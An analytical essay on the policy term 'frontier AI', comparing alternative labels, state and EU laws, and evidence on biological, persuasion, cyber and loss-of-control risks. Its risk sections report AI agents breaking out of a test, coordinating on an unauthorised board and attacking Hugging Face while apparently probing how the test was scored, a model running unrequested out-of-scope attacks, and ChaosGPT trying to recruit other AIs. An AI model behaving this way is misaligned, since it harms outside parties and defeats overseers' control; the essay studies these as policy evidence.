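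A term's wording matters more when a legal text doesn't define it. The Institute for Law & AI warns that courts in many jurisdictions give undefined terms their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts mean. The dictionary meaning of "frontier" is "at the cutting edge", which describes how advanced a model is relative to others. If legislators worried about dangerous models used "frontier AI" without defining it, a court might apply the law only to the most advanced models. The 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum had already noted that the definition by Anderljung and colleagues didn't match this ordinary meaning.

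### What the other names suggest

In *The Knowns and Unknowns of Crossing the AI Frontier*, Forrest introduces frontier models using the 2023 definition and writes that Biden's order calls the same models "dual-use". The two names draw attention to different things, though people often treat them as interchangeable.

| Name | Prominent use | What it suggests | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | UK summit, state laws | Leadership, exploration and the unknown | Whether the test is rank or danger, and who is already affected |
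| Advanced AI | International scientific report, 2024 | Technical sophistication | Where "advanced" begins |
| General-purpose AI | EU AI Act | A wide range of uses | How powerful or dangerous the model is |
| Dual-use foundation model | Biden's executive order | Civilian technology with military uses | Harm that nobody intends |
| Covered model | SB 1047 | That a law applies | Why it applies |

"Advanced AI" is the plainest of these. DSIT, the British department that had published the summit's papers on "frontier AI", used it in the title of its *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024). The post on the Effective Altruism Forum recommends it as a default because it is neutral and free of jargon, but says that speakers will usually have to explain what counts as advanced. Two specialists quoted in the post use the term differently. One means systems significantly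 more sophisticated than those that exist now, which excludes every current model, and the other means the best systems of the time.

"General-purpose AI" has less of this problem, because a model's range of uses doesn't depend on how it compares with its rivals. It also sounds less like science fiction than "AGI". But it covers everything from GPT-4 to a hypothetical system that surpasses people at most tasks, so a law aimed at the most dangerous models must qualify the term. The EU did this by adding "with systemic risk", which made the term accurate but long.

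"Dual-use" comes from export controls, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. That makes it a natural term for a model that could help design either a vaccine or a pathogen. Biden's order also covered models that evade human control. The term suits these less well, because they can do harm without anyone misusing them. It also doesn't distinguish AI models from many ordinary products, since most general-purpose tools have harmful uses.

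"Covered model" avoids nearly all of the objections to "frontier" because it has no meaning outside the statute. Companies can't use it to advertise a model as the best in the world, and it doesn't bring gold miners to mind. But it is unhelpful in public debate, because a voter who hears that a bill regulates covered models learns nothing about what they are, and models covered in California may not be covered in New York. Legislators who object to "frontier" could use "covered model" in the text and describe the danger in ordinary words when they explain the bill.

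The Consumer Federation of America (2025) goes further and objects to treating "AI" as a single thing. It wants lawmakers to start from accurately described harms, since a chatbot that talks to children raises different problems from an algorithm that sets prices. This approach works well when regulators know how people will use a system, but less well when a developer is about to release a general-purpose model with too many possible uses to list in advance.

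### In defence of "frontier"

The best reason to keep "frontier" is that it implies a model is new and poorly understood, which none of the other names in the table does. A model can still be advanced, general-purpose and covered by a law long after people understand what it can do. Shevlane and colleagues made novelty part of their definition, and the idea of treating new models like new chemicals depends on novelty too.

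Using the word "frontier" also doesn't commit a writer to thinking about catastrophe. *Frontier AI Ethics* (Lazar, 2024) describes one group of critics who see in generative AI only the familiar faults of older systems, and another who see a warning of vastly more powerful systems that might threaten humanity's survival. Lazar instead asks what is distinctive about language models that can act as agents, and how they are likely to change society over the next five to ten years. Here "frontier" refers to things that are new and consequential but not apocalyptic.

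But this defence gives the word a third meaning, novelty, in addition to rank and danger. Legislators who want "frontier" to mean "new and poorly understood" have to write that into the definition, and the American state laws don't. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations remains a frontier model under those laws even after researchers have studied it for years.

The phrase "the frontier" also suggests that there is only one. GO-Science wrote in 2023 that frontier AI was only one type of model, that more specialised AI might give the best results for some uses, and that new approaches might combine several narrow systems. A biological model can be at the edge of what is known about proteins but far behind ChatGPT at other tasks.

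## Whether the term steers regulation toward speculative risks

Many critics of "frontier AI" worry less about the word's connotations than about its influence on policy. They say that it leads governments to regulate imagined catastrophes while AI systems discriminate, spread falsehoods and invade people's privacy today. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Parties with an interest in the outcome promoted the term.
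2. The term directs the law toward particular risks.
3. Those risks are speculative.
4. Lawmakers neglect the harms that AI already causes as a result.
5. Therefore the term distorts regulation.

The conclusion holds only if the risks are speculative, because a term that draws lawmakers' attention to real and severe risks is useful. It doesn't depend on the claim about interested parties, which only explains how the distortion might have come about.

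### Who makes the charge

Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues make the argument in terms of power. In autumn 2023, the officials behind the Bletchley summit and the G7's Hiroshima Process described frontier AI as a turning point in history. They produced voluntary commitments, non-binding codes of conduct and light-touch safety institutes, which Leslie and colleagues consider far too little for a problem of that size. Much of the discussion at the summit was about unforeseen capabilities and testing before release, but Leslie and colleagues think it matters more who decides when, where and how companies develop AI, and who gains or suffers from it. They want governments to treat the technology as a global public utility under democratic control.

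Leslie and colleagues' complaint would still apply if the risks turned out to be real. If a test proved that a model could design a pandemic pathogen, they could still object that a handful of companies had decided to build the model. Adding discrimination to the harms in a frontier law wouldn't satisfy them either, because it wouldn't change who owns the models. SB 53 takes a small step toward addressing their complaint. According to AGORA, it sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

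Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue in the journal *AI and Ethics* that stories about catastrophic AI already shape policy. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament. The Center for AI Safety, which issued that warning, later helped draft California's SB 1047. Bareis and colleagues quote a description of the bill as concerned with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", and report critics' view that such bills steer American policy toward speculative threats.

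One review covers 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, selected from 233 search results in September 2024. Many of the papers defined artificial general intelligence poorly or assumed that machines would become conscious. Several gave probabilities for events that nobody knows how to predict. Almost none considered the chips, money and political conditions that an uncontrollable AI would depend on.

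The review is good evidence that much of this literature is poorly grounded, but it shows less about frontier laws. Legislators don't have to rely on those papers, and losing control of AI is only one of the four dangers in the 2023 proposal. Some of the political examples are also doubtful. Bareis and colleagues list the investor Marc Andreessen among the people whose ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk to the centre of US policy, but Andreessen is one of the best-known opponents of regulating AI on those grounds.

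In an opinion piece for ScheerPost, Scott (2026) calls frontier AI "the industry's term" and discusses Pacing the Frontier, an open letter that proposes government-backed management of the most advanced models. Scott fears that governments would come to depend on the few companies that build these models to define the dangers and write the rules. This version of the charge doesn't assume that anyone planned that outcome.

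### Motives and results

Scott's version of the critique is about the term's effect on what legislators do. To show an effect, a critic would have to establish that without the term, legislators would have passed different laws or agencies would have enforced existing ones more strictly. A claim about intent needs different evidence, such as a strategy memo or a lobbyist's email showing that someone chose "frontier AI" to draw attention away from present harms.

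Some campaigners openly tried to steer policy toward extinction risk. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper written for the Bletchley summit, praised the summit's focus on frontier AI and extinction risks. It held that even an "adequate" outcome required governments to acknowledge that continued frontier development poses an extinction risk and agree in principle to limit it. The summit's declaration did neither. It warned of "catastrophic" harm but also listed bias and privacy among the issues to address. The campaigners therefore largely failed. They were also not acting on the industry's behalf, since they wanted governments to stop companies from training ever larger models.

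There is less evidence about companies' motives. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, says that the idea of frontier AI "proved useful enough to gain currency", citing the Frontier Model Forum and the renamed British taskforce. But a term can be useful without being a diversion, and Chinese writers used the phrase years before OpenAI did.

The lobbying record on SB 53 offers little evidence that companies see frontier laws as a convenient distraction. If they did, one would expect them to support such laws. Anthropic backed SB 53, but several business groups opposed it or asked for amendments. According to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, the supporters included the Service Employees International Union, Tech Oversight California and the Little Hoover Commission, an independent state oversight body. The record can't rule out a hidden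 motive, because a company might prefer a frontier law to strict rules on discrimination while publicly opposing both.

Even a proven motive would not settle whether the risks are real. Suppose a tobacco company publicised the dangers of asbestos to distract people from the dangers of smoking. Asbestos would still cause cancer, though the company's motive would be a good reason to check its claims.

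### The harms that frontier laws name

It is easier to check whether the laws concentrate on particular risks, because they specify the harms they cover. The table compares the 2023 proposal with the three state laws and the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Text | Biological and similar weapons | Cyberattack | Evading control | Mass manipulation | Discrimination and privacy |
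|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as disinformation | Left to other rules |
| SB 53, RAISE Act as amended, SB 315 | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes | No | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer finds a systemic risk of this kind |

The California, New York and Illinois laws are so similar that they count as one example rather than three. The definition of "catastrophic risk" in Illinois's SB 315 begins with the same words as California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized". New York's bill was originally narrower in one respect. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, whereas California's law refers to a "foreseeable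 and material risk". New York has since adopted California's wording.

California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes most everyday harms. Its thresholds, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage, match the House draft's, and the harm must come from a "single incident" involving one of the behaviours in the table. Suppose a hiring system rejects 200,000 people because of their race, and each loses $10,000 in wages, for a total of $2 billion. The law would not treat this as a catastrophic risk, because the harm is spread over many decisions, the applicants lost income rather than property, and discrimination is not one of the listed behaviours.

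The cyberattack clause also fails to cover attacks that a skilled criminal directs step by step, however much the model helps, because such attacks have human oversight.

Critics are therefore right that American frontier laws concentrate on a few severe harms. But these harms are much smaller than human extinction, and their death tolls can be comparable to that of an airliner crash, which can kill more than 50 people. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a House of Lords committee that called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned against letting them distract policymakers, but would not rule out catastrophic risks. Arguments that extinction is unlikely don't automatically count against a law about an attack that kills 60 people.

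This focus on catastrophe comes from how legislators defined the harms rather than from the word "frontier". SB 1047 was also about catastrophic harm, but it called its subject "covered models". Other writers use "frontier AI" for a much wider range of risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes crime, damage to the reliability of information, and slow changes in how societies think and organise themselves. It finds current pressures greatest in misuse and crime, information and critical systems, and treats catastrophic and existential risks as a separate category. A legislature could write a frontier law covering the same range of risks, and the label would fit equally well.

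### How speculative the four dangers are

"Speculative" can mean that a harm has never happened, that nobody can estimate its probability, or that there is no evidence for it. In 2023 the harms in Anderljung and colleagues' proposal clearly had not happened yet, and the footnotes cited only early signs of them. One research group, for instance, had connected a language model to an automated laboratory and reported that it would sometimes plan and carry out the synthesis of illegal drugs and chemical weapons. Researchers have since tested all four of the proposal's examples more directly.

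The best evidence on biological weapons is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled building a virus from genetic material. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. In the language-model group, 5.2 percent (about four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent (about five) in the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

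This result is a useful check on claims that chatbots had already made novices dangerous. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks in a statistical model gave an estimate that AI help made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate decrease and more than a doubling. Developers have also released much stronger models since mid-2025, and no comparable laboratory trial of them seems to have appeared. The danger that a novice could make a biological weapon with a model's help therefore remains conjectural.

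The evidence on persuasion is stronger. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are a better measure than survey answers because they cost people money.

The example in the 2023 proposal required more than persuasion, since the model would both produce and spread highly persuasive disinformation with little human instruction. A persuasive argument may be true, and an AI system that can persuade study participants still has to reach people outside the study. There is therefore good evidence that AI systems can persuade people, but not that they can sway a whole population.

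Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's filters for harmful requests switched off. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Such an attack compromises software that its victims depend on. The attacks were simulated, but nobody had asked for them and the targets were outside the scope of the exercise.

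This and OpenAI's decision to rate Astra a Critical cyber risk make it hard to call offensive ability speculative. How much damage it would do is less certain. Anderljung and colleagues noted in 2023 that finding software flaws automatically might help defenders more than attackers if the flaws are repaired quickly enough. A simulation can't show whether defenders would repair them in time, and criminals using the public version would also have to get past the filters.

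AI evading human control is the risk that has moved furthest from theory to experience. In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published its investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

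The incident shows that AI agents can get around their developer's limits and harm an outside company. Much of the literature that Bareis and colleagues reviewed describes agents that pursue lasting power or resist every attempt to stop them, and that scenario remains conjectural after the incident. But a narrow and rather ordinary goal was enough to cause a serious breach, so critics can't dismiss the danger just by arguing that machines won't become conscious or want to rule the world.

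SB 53 is not well suited to incidents of this size. A developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If agents break into another company, injure no one and cause less than $1 billion in damage, the developer must report the incident only if the agents also deceived it in this way. Developers would therefore not have to report some of the best early evidence about the danger the law addresses.

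The state laws also leave out persuasion, for which there is considerable experimental evidence, but include biological weapons, for which the best trial was inconclusive. This suggests that their drafters did not simply follow the evidence. One can defend the choice, however, because a successful biological attack could kill many people before anyone had time to respond, while governments can usually answer disinformation without a new law on AI models. American legislators also have to respect the constitutional protection of speech.

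### Whether present harms lose attention

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues assess the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. As they reconstruct the argument, such talk increases hype and investment, gives technology executives a dominant role in policy debates, lets companies focus discussion on the future, and leads politicians to do the same. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it takes attention from other issues.

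Swoboda and colleagues are especially unconvinced that warnings about extinction drive investment in AI or give technology executives their influence. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT explains this at least as well as the warnings do. Technology executives would have influence without the warnings because they are rich and run important companies. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs between addressing different risks. For example, a developer worried about bias might clean the training data, while one worried about losing control might consider that ineffective.

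One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so readers might want independent support for its conclusions. Some of its evidence is also out of date. The paper cites Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 as a sign that politicians were not fixated on future catastrophes, but he went on to sign SB 53 in 2025.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments between February and June 2024, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw headlines about AI's existential threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits, or saw no headlines. Participants then rated what AI could do and, in the later studies, how likely and how important various outcomes would be.

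Reading about existential threats raised people's belief that AI could cause them by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people continued to rate as more likely. The second study found weak evidence that existential headlines distract from immediate harms. People who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the larger third study did not reproduce it.

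It is easier for a voter to worry about two things at once than for a legislature to pass two difficult bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites the argument of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible.

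One way to examine the institutions is to see what else the same governments have done. All four jurisdictions with frontier rules also have laws on present harms:

| Jurisdiction | Discrimination or employment | Privacy or use of personal data |
|---|---|---|
| California | Civil rights regulations on automated hiring decisions, in force since October 2025 | Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 |
| New York | New York City law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools, enforced since 2023 | State law of 2025 requiring shops to disclose prices set with personal data |
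| Illinois | Law of 2024 against discriminatory use of AI by employers, in force since January 2026 | Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 |
| European Union | AI Act's duties for hiring systems, not yet in force | General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018 |

California still passed other AI laws in the year it passed SB 53. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen AI laws from that year. ZwillGen (2025) describes SB 53 as part of a wider trend in which states were also considering bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions.

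The table is weaker evidence against the charge than it first appears. Several of the laws are older than the policy use of "frontier AI", so the term can't have displaced them. The later ones show that legislators still acted on present harms, but not how much more they would have done without the term. The EU's timing also gives critics some support, because its duties for the most capable general-purpose models began in August 2025, while those for employers and the companies that sell them hiring software have not yet taken effect.

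California's SB 7 is another example that seems to support the critics. The bill would have required employers to tell workers when they used automated systems for decisions such as discipline and dismissal, and to keep a human involved. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, so the state gained a law against possible catastrophes but not one on what software does to workers now. However, Newsom's stated objection was that the bill's requirements were too broad, and employers had strong reasons to oppose it that did not depend on the term "frontier AI".

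Enforcement would provide better evidence. If a state moved investigators from its civil rights agency to a new frontier office, and the agency then brought fewer discrimination cases, the move would clearly have weakened enforcement against present harms. New York has partly avoided this risk by making the largest developers pay for its frontier office. Researchers could also test whether bills on hiring or privacy did worse in states that passed frontier laws than in similar states that only considered them. Until someone does this, the claim that the focus on frontier AI has drawn attention and resources away from present harms is plausible in particular cases but unproven as a general effect.

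### Anticipating harm without pretending to predict it

Anderljung and colleagues wrote that governments should "urgently" address the risks of current AI systems and that frontier regulation should "complement and bolster these efforts". They also thought developers could apply versions of their proposed safety standards, such as risk assessments and outside scrutiny, to current models. This answers the charge that they proposed frontier rules as a substitute for dealing with present harms, though legislators could still adopt one part of the programme and ignore the rest.

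Some critics think governments should stop debating catastrophes altogether. In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* replies with a basic principle of risk management, that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. An accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year, so by this measure it deserves as much effort as a hazard that kills 1,000 people every year.

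The calculation depends on knowing the probability. If the chance is really one in a million, the expected toll is one death a year. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) argues that it makes little sense to call catastrophic AI harms "risks" when nobody can estimate their probability, whereas many present harms are known and fall disproportionately on marginalised groups. One of its examples of catastrophic risk is ChaosGPT, an AI agent with the goal of destroying humanity, which looked up nuclear weapons, tried to recruit other AI systems and posted tweets. It failed, and regulators learned almost nothing from it that would help them calculate the probability of a catastrophe.

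But an unknown probability is a reason to investigate, and SB 53 mainly requires developers to assess and report. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that many possible harms from frontier AI have neither happened nor been "meaningfully imagined", and proposes that analysts construct bad outcomes systematically. A detailed scenario includes steps that researchers can test, unlike a general fear. For example, a scenario in which a novice makes a weapon depends on whether the novice can grow cells in a laboratory, one of the tasks Hong and colleagues measured.

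The philosopher Seth Lazar defends this kind of anticipation within limits. Lazar argues that ethicists should ask what hazards and opportunities would follow if today's systems gained plausible extensions of their current abilities and institutions stayed roughly as they are, rather than predict how the world will turn out. Lazar calls the boundary of such reasoning the "technological horizon" and places purely hypothetical machines beyond it, because too little constrains what people can imagine about them and nobody can influence their design.

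Lazar thinks anticipating a technology's effects is most worthwhile when the technology is advancing quickly, discoveries may reach the public soon, the possible outcomes vary widely, and people can still influence them. Lazar's example of success is algorithmic discrimination, where researchers showed early on that careless use of machine learning would disadvantage minorities. Lazar credits them with reducing the damage. Those who now call discrimination a present harm and catastrophe a speculative one are relying partly on research that was speculative when it began.

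Lazar also denies that concern for future risks must come at the expense of present ones, because whether one cause helps or hurts another is an empirical question. But Lazar criticises theories of existential risk that treat the outcome of superintelligence as knowable without any knowledge of the society that would use it. An attack on today's hospitals by a somewhat better version of Astra is within the horizon, since researchers can test the model and hospitals can prepare. Regulators can do much less with a claim that some future machine will inevitably kill everyone.
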